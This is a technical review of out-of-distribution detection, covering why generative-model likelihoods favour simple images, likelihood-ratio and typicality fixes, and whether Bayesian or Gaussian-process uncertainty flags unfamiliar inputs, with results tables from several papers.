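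No score can have an AUROC above 0.921 here, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. A detector flags a region of inputs. Adding a small patch around x to that region raises the false alarm rate in proportion to the training density p(x) and the detection rate in proportion to the foreign density q(x). To get the most detections at a fixed false alarm rate, one should therefore add the patches with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x) first. Any other region leaves out some patch with a higher ratio than one it includes, and exchanging the two in amounts that keep the false alarm rate fixed would increase detections. Since this holds at every false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio has the highest possible curve of detections against false alarms and so the highest AUROC.

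In the example with N(2, 1), the ratio rises steadily with x, so ranking by x is optimal. In the example with N(0, 0.01), the ratio is highest at zero, where the density of the training data is also highest, so the optimal detector flags the inputs that are most likely under the training distribution.

Bayes' rule leads to the same score. If a share α of all inputs is foreign, the probability that x is foreign is

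P(foreign | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) p(x) / (α q(x)))

which increases with the ratio. Zhang and Wischik point out that ranking by p(x) alone is the special case in which q is constant, meaning that foreign inputs are spread evenly over all possible images. Photographs of house numbers are nothing like that.

A worse model can therefore be a better detector. A Gaussian centred at −1 instead of 0 is the wrong model for the N(0, 1) data, but its AUROC against N(2, 1) is about 0.919. Li and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted Gaussians to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier and then replaced the fitted covariances step by step with a trivial one. The fit to the training data got worse at each step, while the detection of foreign images improved.

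A density also depends on how the input is expressed. If each x from N(0, 1) is replaced by u, the share of the distribution below x, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is therefore 1 everywhere and no longer ranks any value above another, although u contains the same information as x. The ratio q/p stays the same because the change multiplies both densities at each point by the same factor. For images, changing how brightness is coded could similarly reorder the densities.

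Le Lan and Dinh regard this dependence as a cause of the failure on images, but it can't be the whole cause. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change their probabilities. The PixelCNN still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own data.

### Typical sets

One early explanation is that density is the wrong quantity because samples rarely fall where density is highest. The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions peaks at the centre, but a sample almost always lies about 55 units (√3,072) away from it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) starts from this mismatch between typical and high-density regions. A typicality test therefore flags an input if its log density is unusually high or low for the training data, so it would flag both the narrow Gaussian and a constant-colour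 image.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each of many coins lands heads with probability 75%. Typical sequences have about 75% heads, so the all-heads sequence is not typical, though it is more probable than any other single sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, but now the all-heads sequence counts as familiar and the removed sequence as foreign.

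Li and colleagues add that whether a point counts as unusual depends on the statistic used. The centre of the Gaussian is highly unusual when judged by distance from the centre, but ordinary when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for almost every sample.

The test can still be useful as a score. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports that a typicality test on a diffusion model significantly improved the separation of CIFAR-10 from SVHN and from constant images. The test was built for simple foreign sets like these, which have unusually high densities.

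### Errors too small to notice

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the problem to errors in the model instead. They argue that no one would expect a house number in CIFAR-10, however many images it contained, so the true density for such images should be zero and a model that assigns them any density is wrong. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

Their worked example shows how small the error can be. The training distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million familiar images, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and there are 10,000 foreign images. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images gives each of them 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each familiar image. The average log likelihood on familiar images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 foreign images, moving just 0.01% of the probability has the same effect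 on the ranking, and the average falls only to −13.8156. Neither a good likelihood on held-out data nor good samples would reveal the problem.

Kamkari and colleagues found evidence that estimation error is not the full explanation. A flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher densities to MNIST digits than to images it had generated itself, even though its density is by definition exactly right for its own samples. Estimation error may explain why a model puts any density on digits, but low density cannot identify foreign inputs even relative to the distribution the model learned.

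### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues argue that a model can give images of house numbers such high density yet never generate one because probability is density times volume, and the volume around simple images can be tiny.

A model of points in three dimensions could put almost all its probability on a thin disc, 1 unit wide and 10⁻⁸ thick, and one millionth on a distant needle, 1 unit long and 10⁻⁸ wide in the other two directions. The disc has a volume of about 10⁻⁸, so its density is about 10⁸. The needle has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁶, so its density is about 10¹⁰. The needle's density is a hundred times higher, even though only one sample in a million lands there.

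This also explains why the effect runs only one way. Simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones, just as the needle has fewer long directions than the disc. If the foreign images were the more complex ones, a high density over their larger volume would add up to a large probability, so the model would generate them.

This explanation leads to a fix that uses only the trained model. Kamkari and colleagues estimate an input's local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it can vary under the model. They treat an input as familiar only if both its density and its dimension are high. The table compares this method with two older fixes on the same flow and shows what the dimension adds to detection with a diffusion model. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

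| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | SVHN vs CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: density | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Flow: background ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Flow: density and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: density | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
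| Diffusion: density and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

(The first dataset in each pair is the training data.)

The combined score keeps the good results and fixes most of the bad ones, though it remains weak on CIFAR-10 against faces. Its AUROCs are also somewhat inflated, because the method has two thresholds and the calculation uses the best pair for each false-alarm rate. A user could not pick that pair without foreign data.

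### Correcting for complexity and background

Serrà and colleagues noticed that an image's likelihood closely follows how well it compresses. Their complexity correction adds the image's compressed size in bits to its log likelihood, which offsets the higher likelihood of simple images. Ren and colleagues argue that the background of an image dominates its likelihood. They train a second model on corrupted copies of the training images, which keep the background but lose the content, and divide the original model's density by the second model's.

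Zhang and Wischik observe that both are likelihood ratios with a stand-in for the unknown foreign density q. For the complexity correction, the stand-in is a distribution that makes compressible images probable. They conclude that the ratio is the principled method, not a patch. That is right when the stand-in resembles the actual foreign data, but otherwise the ratio gives no guarantee. In the table, the complexity correction fixes the CIFAR-10 model's failure on SVHN but loses more than 0.2 on both of the pairs where plain density was nearly perfect. Kamkari and colleagues say that comparisons often leave out such "easy" pairs, which hides the loss.

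No choice of stand-in would work for every foreign distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that every score, even one that uses the true density of the training data, does no better than chance on some foreign distribution. For example, we can take points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new points occupy only two of the four quadrants, but each has the same density under the Gaussian as before. Density therefore gets an AUROC of 0.5, while the likelihood ratio, which accounts for the two empty quadrants, gets 0.75.

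### Simplicity in other models, including diffusion

Other work looks for the cause in the networks' design. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic transformations that aren't specific to the training images. If pixels in smooth areas are easy to predict, a smooth image of a house number will get a high likelihood from a model that has never seen a digit. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that a flow without convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, detects foreign images better, though its likelihoods are worse.

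Recent evidence suggests that the bias isn't limited to flows. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranks the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network, including a diffusion model and two models that predict pixels in sequence. The rankings were much the same for all but one network, with smooth images above busy ones. The correlation between an image's density and how well it compresses as a JPEG was 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.90 for PixelCNN++, one of the sequential models. The exception was DINOv2, which Lu, Hao and Chen attribute to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

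They then retrained some of the models on only the training image with the lowest density. For the sequential model iGPT, the new ranking of test images by density still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the ranking after full training. For Glow, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. Since removing 49,999 of the 50,000 training images barely changed the ranking, the ranking can hardly reflect how common each kind of image was in the training set. This is the strongest evidence against reading such densities as a record of a model's training data.

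Larger, newer diffusion models have this problem too. Li and colleagues scored images with a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its error at removing added noise as a stand-in for likelihood. This score detected iNaturalist images of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on photographs of textures. The model could often reconstruct the textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

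*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow model to convert the image into noise and tests whether the result looks like Gaussian noise, rather than using likelihood. This removes the bias toward high-density inputs, but the impossibility result applies to any test, including this one.

Kim and Yoon show that a flow's likelihood may depend little on an image's content. One flow gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than its own training data. After they added faint random noise to the SVHN images, the flow gave them lower likelihoods, separating the two sets almost perfectly. They then built a detector that uses a separate pretrained network to measure how closely an image resembles the training data, and adds more noise to images that resemble it less. The detector worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, only the pretrained network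 processes the image, and the flow converts the amount of noise into a score.

### Rare inputs and unknown labels

Even a perfect density model that avoided all these problems would measure how unusual an input is, not a classifier's epistemic uncertainty about the input's label. The density p(x) does not depend on the labels. If one classifier is trained on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and another on the same images with only 100 labels, the density is the same for both, but the second has far more epistemic uncertainty about the label of almost every image.

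An input's density can suggest too much or too little ignorance about it. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed can make any particular dog a hundred times less likely than any particular cat, yet a classifier that separates dogs from cats may be equally sure of both. Conversely, a plain grey image has a very high density under these models but no correct class. Density and ignorance are more closely related in some models, such as Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty shrinks near the training inputs.

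The likelihood ratio has a different problem as a measure of epistemic uncertainty because it depends on the foreign data chosen for the test. Consider a classifier trained on data from N(0, 1). If the foreign data come from N(2, 1), the best possible detector gives an input of −3 a very low out-of-distribution score and an input of 3 a very high one. If they come from N(−2, 1), these scores are reversed. But the training data contain equally few examples near either value, and the classifier's epistemic uncertainty does not depend on the test set. So the score that maximises the benchmark's AUROC cannot in general be an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and a method's AUROC can improve while its uncertainty estimates get worse.

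## Should exact Bayesian inference flag unfamiliar inputs?

Many researchers expect a Bayesian classifier's epistemic uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs, even though the classifier does not estimate how common an input is. Every model with a sizeable share of the posterior has to fit the training data, so these models agree near the data. Nothing forces them to agree elsewhere, so their predictions should differ there and the mutual information should be high. If this is right, an approximate method that scores poorly on the OOD benchmark has probably approximated the posterior badly.

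In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) dispute this reasoning's assumption about inputs far from the data. They name seven papers, some of them their own, that used OOD benchmarks to help introduce new inference methods. They argue that this practice wrongly suggests the exact posterior would do well on those benchmarks.

### Two candidate models

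In one thought experiment, there are only two possible models, g and h, which disagree at every input. The data come from g, but only from a limited range of inputs. After enough observations, h is no longer plausible, so no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs outside that range.

Suppose g gives class A a probability of 0.9 at every input, h gives it 0.1, and both start out equally plausible. The mutual information is 0.368 nats at every input. Each label A multiplies the odds of g against h by nine, and each label B divides them by nine. After nine A's and one B, the odds are 9⁸, or about 43 million to one, and the mutual information has fallen to the same value, less than a ten-millionth of a nat, at training inputs and at inputs from regions with no data.

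If either g or h is correct everywhere, the classifier's confidence far from the data is justified. It would be a mistake only if neither model were correct there. The posterior cannot reveal that mistake, because it only divides belief among the listed models. D'Angelo and Henning set this problem aside by assuming that the list contains a correct model.

A neural network can represent many more than two functions, which makes disagreement far from the data more likely. But a function that fits the data and differs from the others elsewhere adds to the uncertainty only if the prior assigns it some weight.

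### One observation, three priors

Gaussian processes make the role of the prior easy to see, because exact inference takes one line of arithmetic. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between the values at x and x′. After one observation at x₁, with noise variance s², the remaining variance of the function at x is

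k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the observation reduces it. D'Angelo and Henning measure epistemic uncertainty as the square root of the result, since it describes how much the plausible functions differ at x.

The table applies the formula to three kernels, with one observation at x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The RBF kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), favours smooth functions and has a length-scale of 1. The periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/3)), favours functions that repeat every 3 units. The linear kernel, x·x′, allows only straight lines through the origin.

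| Kernel | Variance at 1 (observed) | Variance at 0 | Variance at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.0099 | 0.636 | 0.9999 |
| Periodic | 0.0099 | 0.951 | 0.0099 |
| Linear | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.158 |

Inference is exact in all three rows, but the uncertainty behaves as the common belief predicts only with the RBF kernel. There, at 4, three length-scales from the observation, it is almost back to its starting value of 1. With the periodic kernel, the input 4 is one period from the observation, so the uncertainty is the same as at the observed point. With the linear kernel, the variance is zero at the origin, where there are no data, because every line the prior allows passes through it.

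In this kind of regression, the uncertainty depends on the kernel, the noise level and the positions of the training inputs, but not on the labels.

D'Angelo and Henning explain why the RBF kernel works well for flagging unfamiliar inputs. With many observations, the variance is a constant minus a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs. That sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which approximates the density of the training data by placing a small bump on every data point. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus that density. The argument holds only if the prior variance is the same everywhere and the kernel falls with distance.

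### Infinitely wide networks

A neural network with random weights is a random function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the prior draws the weights independently and scales them to the layer's width, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the number of units grows. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that the infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process, and two groups extended the result to deeper networks in 2018. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, determines the Gaussian process's kernel. This makes exact inference possible without sampling any weights.

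ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For one input, one hidden layer, and weight and bias variances of 1, its kernel gives a prior variance of 1.5 + x²/2, so before the network has seen any data, the variance is 1.5 at the origin and 51.5 at x = 10. In images where black counts as zero, a mostly black picture would have a lower prior variance than a bright one. D'Angelo and Henning also found that the ReLU kernel does not behave like a measure of distance, so both conditions for the density argument fail.

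They tested the consequences on small two-dimensional problems, treating them as regression to keep inference exact. In one, 20 training points came from two separate clusters. The uncertainty of the infinitely wide ReLU network followed the clusters poorly, while a network with cosine activations, whose kernel is close to an RBF kernel, behaved much like the RBF process. In another, the data formed two concentric rings. Only the RBF kernel and a network built from RBF units gave uncertainty that would reveal outliers in the centre or in the gap between the rings.

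Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning sampled their posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which yields true posterior samples if it runs long enough. The uncertainty already looked like that of the infinitely wide network at moderate widths. They also compared two weight priors for one network, one scaled to layer width and one unscaled. Both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty away from it.

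Most of this evidence consists of plots of toy problems. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) say in an earlier workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that computational limits confined their results to low-dimensional problems.

### Digits and clothing

The longer paper adds an image experiment on SplitMNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images from one task at a time and measured how well the uncertainty separated that task's test images from the other eight digits and from the clothing images of FashionMNIST. The table gives averages over the tasks.

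| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length-scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length-scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length-scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| ReLU network | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel looked unsuitable in two-dimensional toy plots but detected clothing images better than every RBF kernel, so the plots did not predict the benchmark results. D'Angelo and Henning say the RBF kernel did worse because it measures distance between raw pixels. A short length-scale leaves some test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, and a long one puts some clothing inside it. No length-scale avoids both errors, because some clothing images are closer to the training digits than some test digits are.

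Although the ReLU kernel had a high AUROC, D'Angelo and Henning found that its points of lowest uncertainty in two-dimensional slices of the image space were images that hardly looked like digits. They propose generating inputs from the regions where a model is most certain and checking whether these resemble the training data. The usual benchmark can miss regions where a model is certain about unfamiliar inputs, because a fixed set of foreign images covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. However, their proposal assumes that a model should be certain only about inputs like its training data, which the periodic kernel puts in doubt.

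### Good generalization against high uncertainty

Prior knowledge that helps a model generalize often applies beyond the range of the data. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the conflict with 35 noisy points from a sine wave, spread over about two periods. They fitted one Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and another with a periodic kernel.

The periodic kernel had a lower error on held-out points from the same range, 0.014 against 0.029, though the two overlapped given the spread between runs. The marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the prior, gives clearer evidence. Its logarithm was −23.5 for the periodic kernel and −27.6 for the RBF kernel, so the data were nearly 60 times as probable under the periodic one. Choosing between priors by marginal likelihood, a standard method, would thus select the model that stays certain far outside the data, while a test with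 far-away inputs as the foreign set would rank the RBF kernel higher.

D'Angelo and Henning give a general reason for this. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees on a model's error, get tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior. If the prior covers only functions of the right kind, the posterior can stay closer to it, but fewer functions are left that could disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

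A single sine-wave example shows that accurate prediction and out-of-distribution detection can conflict, but not how often this matters for real classifiers. The two goals did not conflict in the SplitMNIST experiment, where the RBF kernel with a length-scale of 5 beat the one with a length-scale of 1 on accuracy and on both detection tests.

### More data, less disagreement

Li and colleagues raise a different objection. Mutual information goes to zero as the training data grow without limit, but an aeroplane is still out of distribution for a cat-and-dog classifier, however many cats and dogs the classifier was trained on. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

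In one experiment, a linear layer with three classes (aeroplane, dog and truck) was fitted to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The posterior over that layer came from a Laplace approximation. With more training images, the posterior contracted and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network.

Whether the posterior contracts everywhere again depends on the prior. With 100 observations at x = 1 instead of one, the linear kernel's variance at x = 4 falls from 0.158 to 0.0016. The RBF kernel's variance there stays at 0.9999 however many more observations are made at x = 1. Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty that remains after unlimited training data still counts as epistemic. A linear layer on fixed features is close to the linear case, since it has few parameters and every image helps to determine them. The experiment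 therefore shows the effect in the setting where it is most expected, and is weaker evidence about a full network whose features are also uncertain.

Results for whole networks trained on small datasets are mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) trained a Bayesian network and an ordinary one on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on images of clothing.

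| Training images | AUROC, mutual information of Bayesian network | AUROC, entropy of ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.816 | 0.524 |
| 1,000 | 0.840 | 0.680 |
| 5,000 | 0.938 | 0.793 |

Detection with mutual information improved as the data grew, the opposite of the result with three classes. At these dataset sizes the networks were still learning to recognise digits, and better features probably outweighed any posterior contraction. But the lead over the ordinary network shrank from 0.29 to 0.15, which fits the claim that the Bayesian advantage fades with more data.

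On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, mutual information did worse than the ordinary network's entropy, scoring 0.790 against 0.908 on SVHN and 0.564 against 0.959 on textures. The Bayesian network's total entropy matched or beat the ordinary network on both. Both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and those weights also set the Bayesian network's prior. A prior that stays close to one set of weights leaves the sampled networks little room to disagree, which may explain why mutual information did worse.

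### The case for Bayesian uncertainty far from the data

The best theoretical defence concerns inputs that are extremely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that an ordinary ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident as almost any input is scaled up. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. An input moving outward along a ray from the origin eventually enters a last region, where the logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities) change linearly with the scaling factor. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows without limit, so the largest probability approaches 1.

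Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in two-class problems. Suppose that far out on a ray the logit has mean mδ and standard deviation sδ. Averaging over the weights gives a confidence of approximately

σ( mδ / √(1 + (π/8) s²δ²) )

where σ is the logistic function. As δ grows, the expression approaches σ(m / (s√(π/8))), because the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate. With m = 4 and s = 2, the limit is 0.96, and with s = 8 it is 0.69. The plain network, with s = 0, goes to 1. It is enough to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

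The gains on actual images were small. For a CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer Laplace approximation raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 on SVHN, and from 0.109 to 1.000 on noise images multiplied by 2,000. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that inputs scaled this way are no longer images. For a handwritten-digit network, the last-layer version failed on the scaled noise, with an AUROC of 0.096, but a version covering all layers reached 0.973.

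They also tuned the prior's variance so that the network was confident on validation images and uncertain on images of uniform noise. They argue that tuning only for likelihood on validation images was inadequate because it considers only points near the data. Part of the uncertainty on noise therefore came from tuning the prior on noise, which supports D'Angelo and Henning's claim that the prior matters more than Bayesian inference itself.

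Even when confidence levels off below 1, it can be too high, as the 0.96 above shows. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces this to the variance of the logit, which grows only with the square of δ in a finite network. The paper adds a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many further ReLU units. The variance of this process is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of δ, so the standard deviation of the logit outgrows its mean and the confidence falls to 1 divided by the number of classes. Training data hardly change the added process, so the extra uncertainty comes from the prior, which the researchers chose because they wanted the model to be unsure far from the data.

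### Priors that measure distance

Another response is to build that decision into the model openly. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) starts from a game against nature, in which the label probabilities are known where there is training data and nature may choose any probabilities elsewhere. Away from the training data, a uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. With ten classes, its logarithmic loss is 2.303 nats whichever class is correct. A prediction of 0.5 for one class and 0.056 for each of the others has a loss of 2.89 nats if one of the others is correct.

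To make that prediction, a model has to detect when an input is outside the training data, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it must be "distance aware". Ordinary networks often aren't, because their hidden layers can map very different inputs to nearly the same features. Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, limits how much each hidden layer can stretch or compress distances and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. In their tests, SNGP beat other single-network methods on detection and calibration.

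Liu and colleagues' argument justifies caution against the worst case, whereas a Bayesian posterior averages over the cases that the prior makes plausible. They concede in a footnote that the uniform prediction is conservative. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, and a CIFAR-10 model would do better to lean towards "truck" than to spread its probability evenly. A benchmark that treats CIFAR-100 as out-of-distribution rewards the even prediction.

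Function-space priors offer a more general approach. A Gaussian prior over weights is hard to interpret, and *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the functions it implies tend to become flat as networks get deeper. Researchers therefore specify the prior directly over functions, usually as a Gaussian process, and adapt the inference to it. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this at a practical scale in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* and tested it on medical diagnosis. In earlier methods, the training objective was negative infinity for most priors of interest, a flaw that Cinquin and Bamler (2024) fixed in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) lets users choose the smoothness, length-scale or periodicity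 of the functions. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) instead puts the prior on the weights, and learns both that prior and the activation functions so that a wide network with one hidden layer matches a chosen function-space prior.

Cinquin and Bamler report competitive OOD detection, as does the FSP-Laplace paper, so better-specified priors have not clearly improved benchmark results. D'Angelo and Henning also warned, about methods up to 2021, that one must choose the region of inputs on which to enforce such a prior. Outside that region, the network's own tendencies determine its behavior, and choosing the region in advance resembles training on examples of OOD data.

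### What a low score says about the inference

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came closest to the exact posterior on CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer network across 512 of Google's TPU chips, using computation equal to more than 60 million passes through the training set. The table compares their Monte Carlo samples with a deep ensemble and with two specialised detection methods that use no posterior, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance. The score for the Monte Carlo samples was the highest class probability after averaging their predictions, so it reflects total uncertainty.

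| Foreign data | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

A higher AUROC does not necessarily mean better inference. The Mahalanobis score does not approximate the posterior, yet its AUROC on SVHN was 0.11 higher than that of the Monte Carlo samples from the posterior. About 9% of the Monte Carlo run's predicted probabilities failed a standard convergence check, but imperfect sampling is an unlikely reason for the gap, since the run had the best accuracy and likelihood on ordinary test images (though not on corrupted ones).

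D'Angelo and Henning conclude that one cannot judge an approximate inference method by its OOD scores without knowing how the exact posterior would score on the same problem. With the same network, prior and data, an approximation with an AUROC of 0.95 on SVHN would be further from the Monte Carlo reference of 0.881 than one with 0.87. Even matching 0.881 would be weak evidence that the approximation is accurate, since very different predictions can have the same AUROC. Comparing predictions directly is better. Izmailov and colleagues did this and found that deep ensembles came closer to the Monte Carlo predictions than standard variational inference did.

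A low score shows that the network, prior and inference together produce uncertainty that won't reliably flag that kind of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show which of the three is responsible. It is evidence of a bad uncertainty estimate only if the model had too little information to predict confidently on those inputs. For example, a periodic model that is confident one period beyond its data would fail the test, but if the true function is periodic, its confidence is justified.

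## Can a method pass the test without estimating epistemic uncertainty, or fail it while estimating it well?

An AUROC measures whether a score tends to be higher on out-of-distribution data. Testing whether the score tracks the model's lack of knowledge requires separate evidence, such as a problem with a known correct answer or a check that the score falls as the model learns. Where researchers have some evidence of this kind, they find that methods can pass or fail the benchmark whether they estimate epistemic uncertainty well or poorly.

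| | Separates the datasets | Does not separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model's ignorance | Mutual information of a small deep ensemble | Exact inference with a periodic prior on periodic data |
| Does not follow it | Confidence of a network trained to be unsure about a set of outliers | Mutual information of large networks trained on few images |

The top right case is D'Angelo and Henning's sine wave, a one-dimensional toy regression where the periodic model's uncertainty correctly stays low far outside its data. There is no equally clear case for image classifiers, because nobody knows their true epistemic uncertainty.

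### The confidence of a single network

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) scored CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by the entropy of one network's class probabilities, a score similar to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Entropy separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for the mutual information of five networks.

Yet one network cannot show how much other plausible networks would disagree with it. Two models that are certain of different classes disagree completely, but each has an entropy of zero. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version. If two inputs have the same total entropy but the ensemble's mutual information is higher at one of them, the members' average entropy must be lower there. At least one member is therefore more confident about that input than about the other, even though the ensemble disagrees more about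 it. In their toy example with five networks, the entropy of a single network at unfamiliar points ranged from low to high.

MSP and entropy can still do well because they respond to total uncertainty, which is a good substitute for epistemic uncertainty when the familiar images are rarely ambiguous. On SVHN, the total entropy of the five networks scored 0.977, and their mutual information scored 0.972.

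Scores based on a network's outputs can fail the test on ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and tested whether such scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6. High uncertainty about the label was correct for these photographs, but it was aleatoric. A good epistemic score would be low on them if the network had learned those classes well.

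### Distance from the training features

The Mahalanobis score ignores the network's predictions. It takes the features z that the network computes just before its output layer, the mean μ_c of these features for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. A deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the distance where the variance is 1, but only 0.25 where the variance is 100.

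This distance does not depend on whether all plausible classifiers agree on the input's label. It measures how unusual the input's features are, which may or may not accompany ignorance about the label. Yet in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 better than samples from the near-exact posterior did.

The score can also fail because of limits in the features, which have little to do with how anyone calculates uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet images from foreign ones using their features. Real detectors aren't trained on the foreign data, so this "oracle" approximates the best result that any score based on those features could reach. It still made errors on the harder foreign sets. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible,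 but a non-linear classifier might separate the images better, so the true limit on AUROC could be higher.

A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs features similar to those of cats. This is an extreme case, because no formula applied afterwards can recover information that the features lack.

A second kind of error came from directions in the feature space that were irrelevant to the foreign data. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to choose the most useful directions and dropped the rest, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD hurt detection of textures and of plants and animals, so this correction requires knowing which foreign data to expect.

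### Training a network to be unsure

Outlier exposure raises the test score most directly. During training, the network also sees images from a collection of outliers and learns to spread its probability evenly on them:

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over training images + α × average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the network, and u gives each class the same probability. With ten classes, the outlier term is smallest when the prediction is uniform, at ln 10, or 2.303 nats. If the network instead gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the term is 4.15 nats.

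The target u is the same for every outlier, regardless of what the network could reasonably infer from the image. Training on a pickup truck as an outlier teaches a CIFAR-10 network not to favour "truck". High entropy on similar images later shows that the network has learned this rule, but it is not independent evidence of epistemic uncertainty about their labels.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with outliers from Tiny ImageNet classes and α = 0.5. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points under covariate shift, where the images showed the known classes but came from other photograph collections or had added corruption. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. The usual benchmark contains only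 new classes, so it would show the better detection but not the loss of accuracy.

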